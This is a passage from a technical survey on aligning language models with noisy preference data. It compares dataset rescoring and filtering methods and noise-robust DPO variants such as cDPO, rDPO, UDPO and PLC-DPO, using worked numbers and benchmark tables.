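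The other baselines were easy to beat. The RLHF scores match those of the weak baseline in the PRO experiments, which barely beat SFT on the human pairs. DPO scored five points below CLHA on the human pairs, but it had no access to a reward model. DPO also beat PRO, 59.27 to 58.72, when Song and colleagues added responses from Alpaca instead of ChatGPT. In the later comparison with carefully tuned PPO, PRO scored slightly below its SFT starting point. Beating PRO is therefore not strong evidence that a method is competitive with DPO or PPO.

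### What the ablations separate

Fang and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained on the human pairs:

| Version | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full CLHA | 57.72 | – |
| No target margin | 56.69 | −1.03 |
| No rescoring | 55.48 | −2.24 |
| No contrastive loss | 55.36 | −2.36 |

Each component appears to help. Without rescoring, CLHA is only 0.13 points ahead of PRO, so the reward model's scores account for nearly all of its lead. But removing rescoring disables both switches, so the result doesn't show whether the gain comes from dropping near-ties or from imitating fewer poor answers.

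The margin ablation compares a fixed margin with no margin, because with two responses the difference in rank is always one and every pair has the same target margin. It therefore doesn't test whether the margin should grow with the difference in rank. That could matter only for longer lists, such as those in the ChatGPT data, where CLHA barely improved on PRO.

Rank may also be the wrong basis for the target. In a list with scores of 3.0, 2.0 and −4.0, the second gap is six times as large as the first, but both neighbouring pairs get the same target. CLHA has the scores but uses them only for its two switches, though the SLiC and LiPO experiments disagree on whether using the size of the gap would help.

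Without the contrastive loss, CLHA is just SFT on the chosen responses, with the poorly scored ones left out. This version scored 55.36, level with PRO and 6.5 points above ordinary SFT. Taken at face value, these scores mean that filtering the SFT examples helped as much as PRO's whole ranking loss, and that CLHA's contrastive loss added only another 2.4 points.

Part of that jump could come from a weak SFT baseline. Song and colleagues trained that baseline with a separate reinforcement learning library, and Fang and colleagues appear to have reused its score. Running SFT on all the chosen responses in CLHA's own code would show how much the filtering contributes.

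Another result in the PRO experiments makes the large effect of filtering more plausible. Song and colleagues added one Alpaca response to each human pair, used the training reward model to pick the best of the three, and trained on it with plain SFT and no contrastive loss. The policy scored 57.66, almost the same as CLHA. The comparison is not equal, because that run had an extra response for every prompt. Still, using a reward model to select the SFT targets seems to produce much of the benefit by itself.

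### Word overlap and the evaluation model

Fang and colleagues also report BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the human-chosen response. Removing rescoring raised BLEU slightly but lowered the reward. The higher BLEU isn't necessarily a point against rescoring, because without the SFT switch the policy imitates all the chosen responses, including bad ones, so its answers overlap with them more. In the PRO experiments, the Chain of Hindsight method had the highest BLEU on the human pairs, 24.06, and one of the lowest rewards, 45.00.

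BLEU is nevertheless the only automatic measure in the experiment that doesn't use a reward model, and it doesn't confirm that rescoring improves the answers. The evidence for rescoring therefore depends heavily on the evaluation reward model.

Fang and colleagues avoided the circularity in the SLiC-HF and RRHF tests by using different reward models for training and evaluation, but the two models are only partly independent. Both come from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant, and both start from Pythia language models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. Their scores also seem to agree closely. *Report (draft)*, a draft from the project, gives a rank correlation of 0.88 between reward models of these sizes, probably the same two. That estimate is rough, because the coefficients in the draft's table are consistent with a ranking of only eight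 language models.

If the training and evaluation reward models overrate the same features, such as a friendly tone, a policy trained with the first will score well on the second whether or not people like its answers. Plain SFT and DPO don't use the training reward model, so they can't exploit it this way. CLHA and PRO both use it, so the bias matters less when comparing those two.

The evaluation model was also trained on some of the same kind of data as the policies. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists a tenth of Anthropic's preference data, along with OpenAssistant's own conversations and comparisons from several other sources. If annotators of the Helpful and Harmless data shared a preference, such as for longer answers, the evaluation model may have learned it too. The model is therefore poorly suited to testing whether CLHA removes that kind of noise, since a policy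 that no longer reflected the preference could receive a lower reward.

A more direct test would flip a known share of the labels and measure how much of the lost performance CLHA recovers, but Fang and colleagues didn't run one. They showed that the complete method earns more reward on one naturally noisy dataset, which is weaker evidence for handling noise than the controlled experiments on DPO provide.

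### Human judges and later work

Fang and colleagues also asked people to compare answers from CLHA and PRO, and they preferred CLHA's. This comparison is the best evidence that CLHA's higher reward reflects better answers, because it doesn't depend on OpenAssistant's models.

The earlier human evaluation of PRO shows why sample size matters. Song and colleagues found that PRO, which led RRHF by 3.1 points on reward, won 40% of the human comparisons between them, lost 22.5% and tied the rest. The percentages for each part of the dataset are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 prompts per part, or 80 in all. PRO would then have 32 wins and 18 losses, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. CLHA's lead over PRO is smaller, so confirming it would probably take several hundred comparisons.

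No one appears to have published a replication of CLHA or tested it against newer methods. The only experiments cover one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and one dataset.

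## Rescoring and filtering whole datasets

CLHA uses reward scores inside the training loss, but a developer can instead use them before training to change the dataset. A reward model or judge model (the scorer) scores both responses in every pair. If the response labeled as preferred gets the lower score, the developer can drop the pair, reverse its label or reduce its weight. The resulting dataset works with any loss, and unlike SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank version, this method needs no new responses.

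### Dropping, relabelling and reweighting

The three pairs in this table are invented, and the example assumes the scores are accurate. The gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

| | Flipped pair | Near-tie | Low-quality pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | 0.5 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| Score of the rejected response | 2.5 | 1.5 | −4.0 |
| Gap | −2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
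| Drop pairs with a negative gap | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Drop pairs with a gap below 0.5 in either direction | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Drop pairs whose chosen response scores below −1 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Relabel by score | Reverse | Keep | Keep |
| Keep the label, weight by σ(gap) | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Relabel by score, weight by confidence | Reverse, 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The weight σ(gap) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better. The last row uses 2σ(|gap|) − 1, which depends only on the size of the gap and ranges from 0 for a tie to 1 for a certain preference.

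Checking the order of the scores catches the flipped pair but keeps the other two. Dropping pairs with small score gaps, as CLHA's rule does, removes the near-tie but keeps the flipped pair. Only a cutoff on the chosen response's score removes the low-quality pair. Both kinds of weighting give that pair a high weight because the scorer ranks the two bad answers with high confidence. That suits a contrastive loss, but a developer who adds an SFT term would need a separate weight for that term.

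A trivial change in the scores can change how a near-tied pair is treated. If the two scores were 1.5 and 1.6 instead, the order check would drop the pair and relabelling would reverse it, but the confidence weight would stay at 0.05.

### What agreement is worth

Dropping the pairs where a scorer disagrees with the label can help even if the scorer is no more accurate than the labels. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, the labels and the scorer are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The scorer agrees with the label on 7,450 pairs, of which 225 have wrong labels. Dropping the other 2,550 lowers the noise rate from 15% to about 3%, although half of the dropped labels were correct.

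Relabelling those 2,550 pairs would leave the noise rate at 15%, because every label would then match the scorer, which is also wrong 15% of the time. Relabelling lowers the noise rate only if the scorer is more accurate than the labels.

Dropping the pairs where the scorer disagrees with the label works less well when the scorer and the annotators make the same mistakes. If the scorer repeats 1,000 of the 1,500 labelling errors and makes 500 of its own, the two agree on 9,000 pairs, and 11% of those have wrong labels. Agreement is higher than it would be with independent errors (90% instead of 74.5%), but the filtered data is much noisier. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence of a clean dataset if the scorer learned from similar annotators.

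### Agreement in five open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five public preference datasets:

- TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs from many sources, and the Tulu 3 developers assembled it.
- ORPO, which shares its name with the loss, combines 44,218 pairs from other open datasets.
- UltraFeedback covers more than 60,000 prompts, with GPT-4's ratings as the source of the labels.
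- HelpSteer has 10,681 prompts with human ratings, which the researchers averaged to make pairs.
- Code-Preference-Pairs has about 55,000 pairs, in which the rejected program contains deliberately inserted bugs.

The scorer was FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It agreed with the label on only about 70–80% of pairs in each of the first four datasets. Agreement was higher on the code pairs, where bugs are definite errors that the scorer can detect.

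The disagreements have several possible causes. HelpSteer's score gaps cluster around zero, so many of its pairs are probably near-ties. GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same rating, which makes the label arbitrary. Djuhera and colleagues also cite a human agreement rate of 59–68% for UltraFeedback. FsfairX, which they describe as independent, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it may agree with that dataset more than an unrelated scorer would.

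### Dropping the pairs that disagree

To test whether these pairs do harm, Djuhera and colleagues removed every pair whose rejected response had the higher score and trained on the rest. They applied length-normalised DPO to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after the same SFT stage. The table gives the average score over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

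| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The experiment has no control that drops the same number of pairs at random, but random cuts would be unlikely to help every time. The datasets overlap, so the ten results aren't fully independent. Even so, the rise in all ten averages is better evidence than any one of these small gains.

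The same order check also raised the averages on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps lowered them by 1.08 and 0.67 points. A similar comparison on the larger mixture is harder to use because the scores listed for a filter that combines wide gaps with prompt quality are identical to UltraMix-170k's on every benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

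### The UltraMix recipe

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt and assigned it a task type. The first version kept a pair only if it met these conditions:

- The prompt was good or excellent, and harder than "very easy".
- The chosen response scored higher than the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th percentile for the code pairs.

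Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO. This strict filter barely raised Llama's overall score, from 53.96 to 54.16. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 56.78 to 61.45, but its average on the other 13 benchmarks fell slightly. Scores on IFEval, which measures instruction following, dropped from 80.35 to 79.38 for Llama and from 78.04 to 77.28 for Qwen.

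The order check is unlikely to have caused the drop in instruction following, since using it alone raised IFEval scores for both models on all five datasets. The other conditions changed the mix of tasks. In the fuller of two published breakdowns, information-seeking prompts made up 38.3% of TuluDPO but 31.4% of the filtered mixture, and reasoning prompts fell from 9.1% to 5.6%.

The researchers therefore put back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs that passed the order check. They then put back 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high reward scores, even if the prompts were only of average quality. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. The next table compares it with versions that use only part of the recipe.

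| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, all pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, disagreeing pairs dropped | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, quality and task type but no reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Mixture, strict filter (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
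| Final UltraMix (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Filtering the mixture on one signal gave worse results than using TuluDPO unfiltered. With the reward filter alone, Llama scored 13.82 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 22.66 for TuluDPO. The same kind of filter helped when applied to TuluDPO by itself, probably because it left most of that dataset's balance of tasks in place, whereas pooling five datasets changes the balance before any filtering starts. Reward scores can identify doubtful labels, but they don't indicate how much mathematics or instruction-following data a model needs.

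Simply dropping TuluDPO's disagreeing pairs worked better than the strict filter for Llama and equally well for Qwen. It also accounts for most of the reduction in data, because removing 20–30% of TuluDPO leaves about 191,000 to 218,000 pairs. The full recipe beats that simpler dataset by 1.1 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, compared with 2.1 and 2.5 over unfiltered TuluDPO.

The final step raised Llama's average by 0.68 points while adding a net of only 3,000 pairs. The published source shares imply a larger change in the data, with about 12,000 more pairs from TuluDPO and about 9,000 fewer from UltraFeedback. Removing duplicates may have replaced UltraFeedback's version of some prompts with TuluDPO's. The gain could therefore come from different responses as well as from the restored tasks.

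The final UltraMix also beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The strict version scored below TuluDPO on two of them.

### Wide gaps or close pairs

A filter can also use the size of the score gap. Gao and colleagues tested this on summarisation and dialogue data to which they had added noise. They converted each gap into a confidence between 0.5 and 1 with the Bradley-Terry formula and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of about 1.4 points, removed more than half of the pairs.

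For stochastic and Gaussian noise, this threshold significantly improved the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks. Both kinds of noise mostly flip pairs with small gaps, so dropping those pairs removes many of the errors. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse.

With random flips, the noise rate among the remaining pairs was the same at every threshold, because these flips are as common among pairs with wide score gaps as among pairs with narrow ones. This implies that the filter did not check whether the label agreed with the scores. That check would have caught every flip, because the gold reward model that supplied the scores also defined the correct labels. The experiment therefore shows what confidence filtering can do with a perfect scorer, and a real one would remove fewer errors.

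In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that almost the opposite rule worked. They scored the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by their similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. They set aside the third of prompts with the widest spread of scores and grouped the rest by average score. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B.

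| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Wide spread | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Narrow spread, low scores | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Narrow spread, high scores | 17.7% | 25.2% |

Training on the third of pairs with close, high-scoring responses roughly matched training on the full dataset with DPO and beat it with SimPO. The third with close but low-scoring responses did much worse, so quality mattered as well as closeness. Lee and colleagues argue that obvious preferences add little to training because the model can already distinguish the responses.

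Gao and colleagues concentrated false labels among the close pairs in two of their three settings, whereas GPT-4 may have labelled many of UltraFeedback's close pairs correctly. Close pairs could therefore be worth dropping only when their labels are unreliable, but neither experiment varied both the gap and the noise on the same data.

### Weighting by a small model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a reward model with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the labelled pairs and used it to relabel the other 70%. They then trained a much larger policy on the relabelled pairs, weighting each pair's loss by confidence as in the last row of the first table.

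On the dialogue data, the small models matched the human labels only 63–69% of the time. Yet policies trained with DPO on the small models' weighted labels scored higher, on average across three datasets, than policies trained on the original labels for the same pairs. The averages were 60.3% versus 58.4% for a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, and 75.6% versus 73.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

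Weighting also did better than a hard cutoff. It averaged 72.3% on the dialogue data, compared with 68.5% when Afzali and colleagues kept only the most confident 30% of pairs and 67.5% when they kept 40%. A milder formula, in which even a tie keeps half its weight, did worse than the main one, which suggests that part of the gain comes from reducing the influence of near-ties.

The comparison with human labels is less secure. Each score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the policy's answer above the answer from its own SFT starting model. The starting models also differed, because one was trained on responses chosen by people and the other on responses chosen by the small model. A weaker starting model is easier to beat, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better final policy. Afzali and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and the "human"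 labels in their UltraFeedback tests came from GPT-4.

### When the score overrules the label

These policies learned from all the small model's labels, including the many that matched the original ones. For a more direct test, Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B twice, once with each set of labels, on the 1% of UltraFeedback where GPT-4's ratings least matched their own similarity scores.

| Measure | DPO, GPT-4 labels | DPO, score labels | SimPO, GPT-4 labels | SimPO, score labels |
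|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench win rate | 25.6% | 28.8% | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 4.55 | 4.47 | 4.51 | 4.54 |
| Evol-Instruct win rate | 24.3% | 24.8% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| Evol-Instruct score | 5.82 | 5.90 | 5.88 | 5.89 |

The score-based labels did better on six of the eight measures, but most of the differences were tiny. The subset was also so small that training barely changed the model, which had an MT-Bench win rate of 27.8% beforehand. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and gave the benchmark scores, which could favour the score-based labels. The result shows that scores can correct some bad AI labels, but the experiment didn't test them against human judgement.

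Similarity scores can catch some of GPT-4's scoring errors. For example, one prompt asked for a short answer to who sings a song in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 scored the correct reply, "LaVern Baker", at 2.75 and two wrong replies at 3.25 and 3.0. The similarity score was 1.0 for the correct reply and at most 0.22 for the others. This method works well when there is one right answer and a reliable reference, but a good answer to an open-ended question may be very different from GPT-4o's.

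Research on reward models offers stronger evidence for relabelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) curated 40 million preference pairs and accepted about 26 million. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding those pairs to the training data raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The extra data alone probably does not explain this gain, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier test brought no improvement. The curation pipeline combined human labels, several language models and trained reward models, so its judgements were probably more accurate than many of the original labels, as relabelling requires.

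### Human, model and combined labelling

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking labels during the first round of their pipeline. Adding data checked only by language models improved the reward model by just 0.1 points. Human checking improved it the most, by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels improved the result by 0.9 points over using them without such examples, and required few extra resources.

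The quality of the human labels depended on what the annotators had to work with:

| Human checking | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| With model-written notes on the task and criteria | 72.1 |
| With notes, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The annotators worked on three different subsets of the data, whose scores already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The 0.4-point gain from unaided checking could therefore be chance, but the full procedure's 3.2-point gain is unlikely to be. The full procedure, which produced the best "human" labels, relied partly on machines. Annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision themselves.

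These scores are for reward models on benchmarks of paired answers. A policy trained with DPO on the same labels might benefit by a different amount.

### The scorer's own taste

A scorer makes errors and has biases, so a label that agrees with it can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues compared scorers on a benchmark of real human preferences. Eight earlier open reward models picked the preferred response 59–64% of the time, GPT-4o did so 68% of the time, and their new 8-billion-parameter model 77%. A scorer that is 60% accurate would contradict many correct labels.

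Some of the errors depend on style. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better of two answers when they differ in style. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly 88.9% of the time when the better answer was the more elaborate one, but 42.1% of the time when it was the plainer one. Filtering with that model would remove many labels that correctly prefer the plainer answer, and the policy would learn to prefer elaborate ones. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5% on the same two tests, so the size of this bias depends heavily on the scorer.

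Filtering can also erase legitimate disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed replies to a certain kind of question, 30% prefer brief ones, and the scorer follows the majority. Dropping every label the scorer contradicts leaves only labels that favor detail. DPO's optimal implicit reward margin is 0.85 on the original labels, but no finite margin is optimal on the filtered ones, so the policy learns a stronger preference for detail than the annotators expressed. As with CLHA, filtering can also drop correct labels on hard questions when the scorer knows less than the annotator.

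The best evidence against this objection comes from tests that aren't scored by a reward model. When Djuhera and colleagues dropped disagreeing pairs, scores rose in all ten comparisons on MATH and IFEval, and in nine on GSM8K. These benchmarks check final answers or compliance with explicit instructions, so a policy can't do well just by writing in a style that the reward model scores highly. The dropped pairs were, on balance, poor training data for those skills. But the benchmarks provide little evidence about contested questions, where losing minority judgements would matter most.

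A second scorer helps show whether a result depends on one model's quirks. Lee and colleagues first selected data using similarity scores, then repeated the selection with a reward model and with GPT-4's ratings. With all three scorers, the data with a narrow spread and a high average score did better than the other two groups, but the size of the benefit varied. With SimPO, the selected third reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 27.6% using the reward model and 25.2% using similarity scores, but only 16.3% using GPT-4's ratings, slightly below the full dataset's 17.5%.

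Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with an earlier Skywork reward model on TuluDPO and ORPO and found similar distributions of score gaps. This is a weak check because two reward models can produce the same distribution but flag different pairs as mislabeled. Counting how often both models score the rejected response higher on the same pair would be more informative.

They also didn't have people review the dropped pairs, so the shares of flipped labels, near-ties and minority judgements among them are unknown. At 75% agreement, the filter removes about 68,000 pairs from TuluDPO. Careful human checks of 400 randomly chosen ones would give the share of flipped labels to within about five percentage points.

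## Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer with no reward model to check the labels can still use a loss that allows for wrong labels. Some losses take an assumed noise rate as a setting and correct for it on average. Others use each pair's implicit reward margin during training to give less weight to labels that contradict the policy. Most of these methods leave the dataset unchanged and need about as much compute as DPO.

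### Three corrections for an assumed flip rate

The losses cDPO, rDPO and UDPO are all based on the assumption that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, regardless of the prompt or responses. They also use DPO's implicit reward margin m, for which the ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(m).

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε instead of certainly right:

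cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

The cDPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, where the margin m is log((1 − ε) / ε). With ε at 0.2, that is log 4, or about 1.39. If the margin grows past this point, the gradient reverses and training narrows it. Like IPO, cDPO therefore limits how far one flipped pair can eventually move the policy.

But smoothing doesn't correct the flipped labels. Suppose careful annotators would always prefer the same kind of answer, and 20% of the labels on a group of similar pairs are wrong. DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 in favour of the better answers. cDPO discounts every label, including the correct ones, which weakens all the preferences the policy learns. With a smoothing rate of 0.2, the effective share favouring the better answers drops from 0.8 to 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68, and the margin settles at 0.75.

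Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, instead subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

rDPO loss = [ −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε matches the true flip rate, the average of this loss over correct and flipped labels equals the DPO loss on correct labels alone. That makes rDPO unbiased, although the loss on any single pair can be far from its correct-label value. The divisor 1 − 2ε falls from 0.6 at a flip rate of 20% to 0.2 at 40%, so chance differences between batches have a larger effect as the rate approaches one half.

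Unbiased DPO (UDPO), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, sets a = ε / (1 − ε) and uses

UDPO loss = −log [ (e^m + a) / (e^m + 1) ]

Apart from a constant, this equals −log[ (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m) ]. The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, whether that label is correct or flipped. The policy's margin can then describe the true preference, while ε accounts for labeling errors.

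UDPO's formula resembles cDPO's, but cDPO averages two losses, while UDPO averages two probabilities and then takes the logarithm. With the constant included and ε at 0.2, UDPO's loss can't exceed 1.61 however strongly the policy contradicts the label, whereas the DPO and cDPO losses have no upper limit.

### Gradients at a 20% flip rate

The table gives the gradient of each loss with respect to m, with ε = 0.2. A negative value means training pushes the policy towards the label.

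| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.98 | −0.78 | −1.32 | −0.05 |
| −2 | −0.88 | −0.68 | −1.21 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.45 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.02 | +0.18 | −0.35 | −0.01 |

At a margin of −2, the policy clearly disagrees with the label, so the label is suspect. rDPO still pushes the policy harder towards that label than DPO does, which makes sense only when the correctly labelled pairs are included in the sum.

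Suppose the policy correctly favours the better answer by 2 in each of five similar pairs, but one pair is mislabelled. The margin is then 2 for the four correctly labelled pairs and −2 for the mislabelled one. In the next table, positive numbers represent pushes towards the better answers.

| Loss | Four correct labels | One flipped label | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.48 | −0.88 | −0.40 |
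| cDPO | −0.32 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| rDPO | +1.81 | −1.21 | +0.60 |
| UDPO | +0.35 | −0.23 | +0.11 |

Under DPO, the flipped label outweighs the four correct ones, so the policy loses some of what it had learned. rDPO pushes harder on the flipped pair, but it increases the push on the correct pairs by a larger factor. Its net push is 0.60, or 0.12 per pair, which is exactly what DPO would give if all five labels were correct.

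Correct labels outnumber flipped ones by four to one here, so the group's average update is in the right direction as long as a flipped pair's gradient is less than four times as large as a correct pair's. In DPO, this ratio is e^m at a margin of m. It reaches four at a margin of 1.39, where DPO settles on such data, and 7.4 at a margin of 2. In both rDPO and UDPO, the ratio is 2.7 at a margin of 2 and never reaches four.

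This cancellation only works if the margins on the five pairs move together. Over several passes through a dataset, a large model can memorize the flipped pair separately from the other four, and rDPO then pushes it towards the wrong answer at full strength. The push also never reaches zero. With ε at 0.2, it falls to 0.33 at large margins and stays there, and the loss has no lower limit.

UDPO updates the policy most strongly at a margin of −0.69 and less on either side, so labels that the policy strongly contradicts have little effect. This makes it harder for the policy to memorise flipped labels but, as with KTO, correct labels also have little effect when the policy is badly wrong.

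Because every margin starts at zero, these losses can respond to a suspicious label only after the policy has learned something from the others.

### When the flip rate is unknown

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less for UDPO, because overestimating the rate is safe. They assume that a careful annotator would always choose the same response and that mistakes affect fewer than half the labels. They prove that, under those conditions, UDPO's best margin favors the correct response and has no finite limit, provided ε is at least as high as the true rate.

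In a simulation with a single pair, ordinary DPO's estimate of the preference settled at one minus the noise rate. UDPO recovered the true preference at noise rates of 20% and 40%, with its setting fixed for 40% in both cases. Underestimating the noise rate still leaves some bias. If 40% of the labels are wrong and ε is 0.2, UDPO settles at a margin of 0.69, compared with 0.41 for DPO.

The paper recommends setting a to 0.8 in practice, which is equivalent to a noise rate of 44%. The largest possible gradient is then only 0.06, so the paper also offers a variant, α-UDPO, that multiplies the loss by a constant to bring the maximum gradient back to 1.

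A high value of a is safe only if every minority label is a mistake. If annotators honestly split 70 to 30 between detailed and brief answers, UDPO with a at 0.8 treats the 30% as errors, so its best margin is infinite, compared with 0.85 for DPO. At this setting, UDPO eventually treats any majority above about 56% as a certainty. It is therefore better suited to factual slips than to questions on which people's values differ.

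### Weights that depend on the policy

Wu and colleagues' Dr.DPO weights each pair in a batch in proportion to exp(−loss / β′), where the loss is the pair's DPO loss and β′ controls how sharply the weights vary. It doesn't need a flip rate. With β′ at 1, the weight is proportional to σ(m), where m is the pair's margin, so a pair at a margin of −2 gets about one-seventh of the weight of a pair at 2. DPO's gradient is about seven times as large for the first pair, so the two contribute equally to the update, and four correct labels at 2 outweigh one flipped label at −2.

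Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to choose the weights. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjust the network so that the policy's preference stays the same for both versions of the prompt. They also tried using σ(m) as a fixed weight. The learned weights did better in four of six settings, and the fixed weight did slightly better in the other two.

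ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, weakens the gradients of pairs whose labels seem uncertain. It alternates this training with rounds of filtering that remove pairs that are likely mislabeled. The filtering uses the policy being trained instead of an outside reward model.

DPO-PRO uses a different kind of label. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an estimate q of the probability that one response is better, which could come from several annotators' votes or repeated queries to an AI judge. They then train on the least favourable probability within a certain distance of q:

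q ± √( ρ · q · (1 − q) ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The setting ρ controls the distance. The formula uses the minus sign if the policy already favours the response that q describes, and the plus sign otherwise. With q at 0.7 and ρ at 0.1, the training target is 0.56 if the policy favours the majority's choice and 0.84 if it doesn't. The policy's margin settles at about 0.22 instead of DPO's 0.85.

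The adjustment is largest for labels near 50% and disappears for labels of 0% or 100%, so a dataset with a single yes-or-no label per pair gives exactly the DPO loss. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels beforehand, as cDPO does, but that again requires guessing the error rate.

### How PLC-DPO treats a pair

*PLC-DPO*, released in August 2026, allows a label to be clean, flipped or tied. It judges which is most likely from the policy's own margin, in these steps:

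1. Compute the pair's implicit reward margin m, as in DPO.
2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their standard deviation. The result, z, shows how unusual the pair is.
3. Give the pair three scores: z / 0.55 for clean, −z / 0.55 for flipped and −|z| / 1.15 for tied. Add a fixed starting score to each, then turn them into weights that sum to one with a softmax.
4. Use the weights to average three losses. The clean loss is DPO's −log σ(m), the flipped loss is −log σ(−m), and the tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero.
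5. Mix this average with the ordinary DPO loss. The more the largest weight stands out, the larger the share of the corrected loss, up to 85%.

The figures are from the default version, which uses only the DPO loss for the first 7% of training because early margins carry little information. The weights are held constant during each policy update, so the update can't lower the loss by changing how a pair is classified.

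The next table shows the calculation for three pairs, assuming a running average of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and equal starting scores. The developers don't report the starting scores, so these numbers are only illustrative.

| Margin | z | Clean weight | Flipped weight | Tied weight | DPO gradient | PLC-DPO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.88 | −0.07 |
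| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.45 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

For the pair at −2, PLC-DPO treats the label as almost certainly wrong, but the net gradient still points slightly towards the label. The policy already ranks the other response higher, so the flipped loss adds little. PLC-DPO therefore cancels most of the label's effect on the gradient but does not reverse it.

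The pair at 0.2 shows a side effect of step 2. The policy agrees with the label, but its margin is below average, so most of the weight goes to the flipped state. Many pairs have below-average margins even in a perfectly labelled dataset. Starting scores that favour the clean state would soften this effect, and the developers' figures suggest that they used such scores. With 5% of labels deliberately flipped, the average weights were 0.68 for clean and 0.27 for flipped, but the method still gave the flipped state the largest weight on 26% of the pairs.

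All these calculations use log-probabilities that DPO already computes. In a short timing test, 110 training steps took 377 seconds with PLC-DPO and 378 with DPO.

### UDPO's tests at 0%, 20% and 40% flips

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 1.7B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and on TL;DR summaries. They used the original labels, then repeated the training after randomly flipping 20% or 40% of them. GPT-5 compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model on 1,000 prompts per dataset. The table averages the win rates over the two models and two datasets.

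| Loss | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
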